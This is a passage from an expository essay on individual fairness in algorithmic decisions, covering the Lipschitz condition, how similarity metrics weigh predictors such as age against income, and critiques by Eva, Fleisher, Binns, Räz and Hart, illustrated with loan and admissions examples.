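Prediction is the most natural source for an exchange rate. If a year of age is as informative about repayment as $750 of income, the auditor could use $750 per year as the rate. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this judges the fairness of one predictive algorithm by using another, whose own fairness must then be checked. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. Using a different test would raise the question of why that test isn't good enough for the original algorithm.

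Eva adds that many models can be equally accurate and still rely on different predictors, so accuracy doesn't single out a metric. Letting each person choose a metric from the most accurate ones doesn't help either. A member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that ignores racial bias, and the algorithm could then count as fair to that person only because of that choice.

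The scale also depends on which outcome the bank chooses to predict. Suppose a year of age counts as much as $750 of income in predicting repayment, but as much as $3,000 in predicting how much profit a customer will bring. Quinn is nearer to Ana at the lower rate, and Paul is nearer at the higher one. Both rates are facts about the bank's customers, but neither shows whether Ana's complaint should depend on repayment or on profit. A charity that lends to the people in greatest need would want a third rate.

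Weights chosen to predict the right outcome can still be wrong. Fleisher describes a university whose system prefers white applicants and predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. A second university uses affirmative action, and its system treats a black applicant with 1250 on the SAT, a US admissions test, as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric that takes race into account. The idea of similarity alone doesn't distinguish them, so anyone who thinks only one is unfair is relying on a moral view about when race may count.

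Facts do matter once someone has taken such a view. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns imagines an admissions panel that believes disadvantage costs one group an average of 100 SAT points. The panel could then count a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. The figure of 100 is an empirical estimate that better evidence could change, but the decision that applicants shouldn't suffer for circumstances beyond their control is a moral one. The third step holds in the sense that the number can be estimated from data only after someone has said what it is for.

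Räz examines a definition, which he calls absolute individual fairness, that compares people without using the predictors. Two people with the same true chance of an outcome, such as succeeding in a job, must get the same prediction, so nobody has to weigh income against age. But with detailed records, almost everyone may have a slightly different chance, and the requirement then constrains almost nothing. Guion's 1966 definition had the same problem.

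Eva prefers to compare groups instead of individuals. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their actual rates of the outcome. This avoids the need for a metric for individuals, although someone still has to choose the outcome and the groups. It can also miss what happened to Ana, because if an algorithm swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, the group's average stays the same. Eva accepts this and recommends also using other group measures, such as error rates.

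### Values without a common measure

For some tasks there may be no right rate. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee that can't decide between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charities, while Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee agrees that her application has improved but still can't decide, and Fleisher thinks this is reasonable.

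If being undecided between two applicants means that they are equally far from the ideal one, no metric can represent the committee's view. Bridget would have to be as far from the ideal as Claire is with 1300 and also as far as Claire is with 1320, but Claire is closer with 1320. Fleisher concludes that the values involved, such as community and intellectual achievement, are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

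Another reading is that the committee has only a rough rate. Suppose its members can say only that volunteering is worth between 50 SAT points less and 50 points more than the science prizes. Claire's extra 20 points then don't determine whether she ranks higher, though an extra 60 would. Claire with 1320 still ranks above Claire with 1300 at every rate in the range, so there is no contradiction. Fleisher counts this kind of indeterminacy as incommensurability too, and it rules out a single metric but still allows an audit that uses a range of rates.

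### Scales that nobody chose

The fourth step is that whoever sets the scale has already judged what matters. Taken literally, that is often false. When software computes distances from raw columns, a year of age may count as much as $1 of income, though probably nobody at the bank or the auditor's firm ever judged the two equivalent. The verdict still depends on that exchange rate. It is more accurate to say that a verdict is only as well justified as its exchange rate, and that a rate nobody chose has no justification.

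The step is also too strong in easy cases. People who disagree about the exact value of a year can still agree that Quinn is nearer to Ana than Paul is, if all the values they propose are low enough. They still need to agree that higher values are unreasonable, which is also a moral judgement, but a much less demanding one.

### Whether "like cases alike" is empty

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the maxim "treat like cases alike" incomplete. Any group of people resemble one another in some ways and differ in others, so the maxim gives no guidance until someone decides which resemblances are relevant. He compared justice to tallness. A tall child may be the same height as a short man, because the standard for being tall depends on what kind of thing it applies to.

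Hart also described where the missing standard can come from. When a court applies a statute, the statute determines which resemblances are relevant, and treating like cases alike means applying it impartially to everyone it covers. People need some other standard to judge whether the statute itself is just. Similarly, a regulator's metric could settle whether a bank had treated Ana and Ben alike, but not whether the metric itself was good.

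Peter Westen made a more radical charge in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), which Binns cites when discussing the weakness of consistency as a principle. Westen argued that people are alike in the relevant sense only by some standard of how to treat them. Under a standard that everyone who earns over £30,200 should get a loan, two people who earn more than that should both get one. Adding that they are equals and deserve equal treatment only repeats the standard. Goodman had made a parallel point about similarity, arguing that saying two things are alike in having some property just means that they both have it.

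Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 1983 that equality has some effect of its own, because it creates a presumption that people should be treated the same and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat them differently. Ana's bank would have to explain why £400 and a month justified different answers. The presumption doesn't settle which explanations are good enough, so Hart's point still holds.

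A further reply to Westen is that his charge fits a standard that fixes what each person should get, which a similarity metric doesn't do. The Lipschitz condition uses the metric to limit how much two people's chances can differ. If Ana and Ben are 0.05 apart, the bank may give them chances of 75% and 80%, or of 10% and 15%, but not of 50% and 80%. No rule about Ana alone or Ben alone sets this limit. The principle therefore has content once a metric is in place, even though it can't supply the metric.

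Fleisher concludes from this that individual fairness is not a definition of fairness. A definition should help people who don't yet know what is fair, but individual fairness helps only those who have already decided which differences may count. Fleisher considers the reply that accepting the principle might make people's moral judgements coherent. He answers that this could justify believing the principle but wouldn't make it a definition, since most justified beliefs aren't definitions.

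### Unfair decisions that satisfy the condition

To define fairness, treating similar people similarly would also have to be sufficient for it, and Fleisher gives two counterexamples. A college that rejects every applicant, including those who would have done well, treats similar applicants similarly. A risk assessment also treats similar defendants similarly if its makers raise every defendant's score by the same large amount for no reason.

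Fleisher defends calling these decisions unfair, rather than unjust or mistaken, on the grounds that nobody would want to correct a rejected applicant who used the word. Ben-David and colleagues hold that fairness always involves a comparison between people, and that the treatment of one person on their own can only be right or wrong. On their view, the rejected applicants have a serious complaint, though not one about fairness. But their own work shows how little a purely comparative standard can require. Suppose a bank approves one of ten similar applicants and refuses the other nine. The nine have a complaint, yet the bank can remove it by refusing the tenth applicant too, which helps nobody.

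Räz points out that rejecting everyone need not discriminate against any group, and looks for changes to the scores that harm some groups more than others. He starts with scores that satisfy the Lipschitz condition and alters them without moving any two people's scores farther apart. The new scores therefore also satisfy the condition, whatever the metric.

Suppose 20% of women and 10% of men have scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, and 30% of each group score higher. One of Räz's methods flattens this range: everyone in it gets 0.4, and everyone above it loses 0.1. Another folds the range over, so that 0.41 becomes 0.39 and 0.5 becomes 0.3, and everyone above it loses 0.2. The average scores then fall by these amounts:

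| Change | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Folding | 0.080 | 0.070 |

Women lose more because more of them were in the target range. Folding also puts the stronger applicants in that range below the weaker ones, which could later make the group look less able than it is.

These methods work only where the groups' score distributions differ, and a comparison of group averages would reveal the effect. Someone might also flatten scores innocently, for instance by sorting them into risk bands. Someone who controls the metric doesn't need to alter the scores. Räz showed that if the metric puts every two people at distance 1, any decision rule complies, provided the dataset is detailed enough. He concludes that the condition can be almost empty without substantive limits on the predictors and the metric.

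### Treating people as individuals

Binns argues that individual fairness, despite its name, does not treat people as individuals. He contrasts it with individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each person's own case without generalising from others. An individually fair model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so in effect it sorts people into very small groups. A human reviewer might come closer to individual justice by considering facts missing from the data.

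Räz disagrees that the two are incompatible. With enough predictors, no two people have the same values, and the differences between any two people could justify treating them differently. But every decision rule would then satisfy the fairness requirement.

Ben-David and colleagues ask instead what makes a notion of fairness individual. Besides comparison, they require finite evidence, meaning a small set of people and decisions that proves the unfairness regardless of who else is in the population. They also require the notion to identify who was mistreated. The Lipschitz condition meets the evidence requirement, because a single pair is enough to prove a violation. It doesn't identify a victim, because it restricts differences in treatment without specifying which treatment is worse. They also remark that the condition "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to the search for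 a metric. *Exploring Desiderata for Individual Fairness* reports that some properties people might want from an individual notion are incompatible with one another.

Nearest-neighbour measures fail the evidence requirement. If the bank refused Ana and approved all five of her nearest neighbours, that would seem to prove her complaint. However, if it also refused five new applicants who were even closer to her, they would replace those neighbours and her score would be perfect. The Lipschitz condition has the same problem when predictors are standardised. Under z-scores, the opposite decisions about Ana and Paul satisfy the condition at the first bank but would violate it at the richer one, only because different people applied there. A complaint based on a pair of people can hold regardless of who else is in the table only if someone sets the scale independently of those other people.

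### What one shared scale rules out

The argument succeeds against individual fairness as a definition, but the principle is still useful. Fleisher sees promise in using a metric to collect judgements about what is fair, and then using the Lipschitz condition to find decisions that conflict with them. When the metric is public, as Dwork and colleagues proposed, people can also see and argue about a judgement that would otherwise stay hidden in the software. Räz grants that making such choices explicit has some merit, but doubts that they always have to take the form of a metric. He suggests that a condition that preserves people's order may be more appropriate for some tasks.

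Requiring a bank to use one scale for everyone can constrain it even before anyone agrees on what the scale should be. Suppose the bank answers Ana's complaint by saying she is more like Quinn, whom it refused, than like Paul, whom it approved. Under Euclidean distance, this is true only if a year of age counts for less than about $2,268.

Leo, who is 40 and earns $60,000, then complains about his own refusal. He points to Mia, who is 48, earns $62,000 and got a loan. The bank answers that he is more like Noor, who is 41, earns $90,000 and didn't get one. That is true only if a year of age counts for more than about $3,771 of income. No single exchange rate supports both answers, so the bank has to withdraw one of them or explain why Leo's case calls for a different scale from Ana's.
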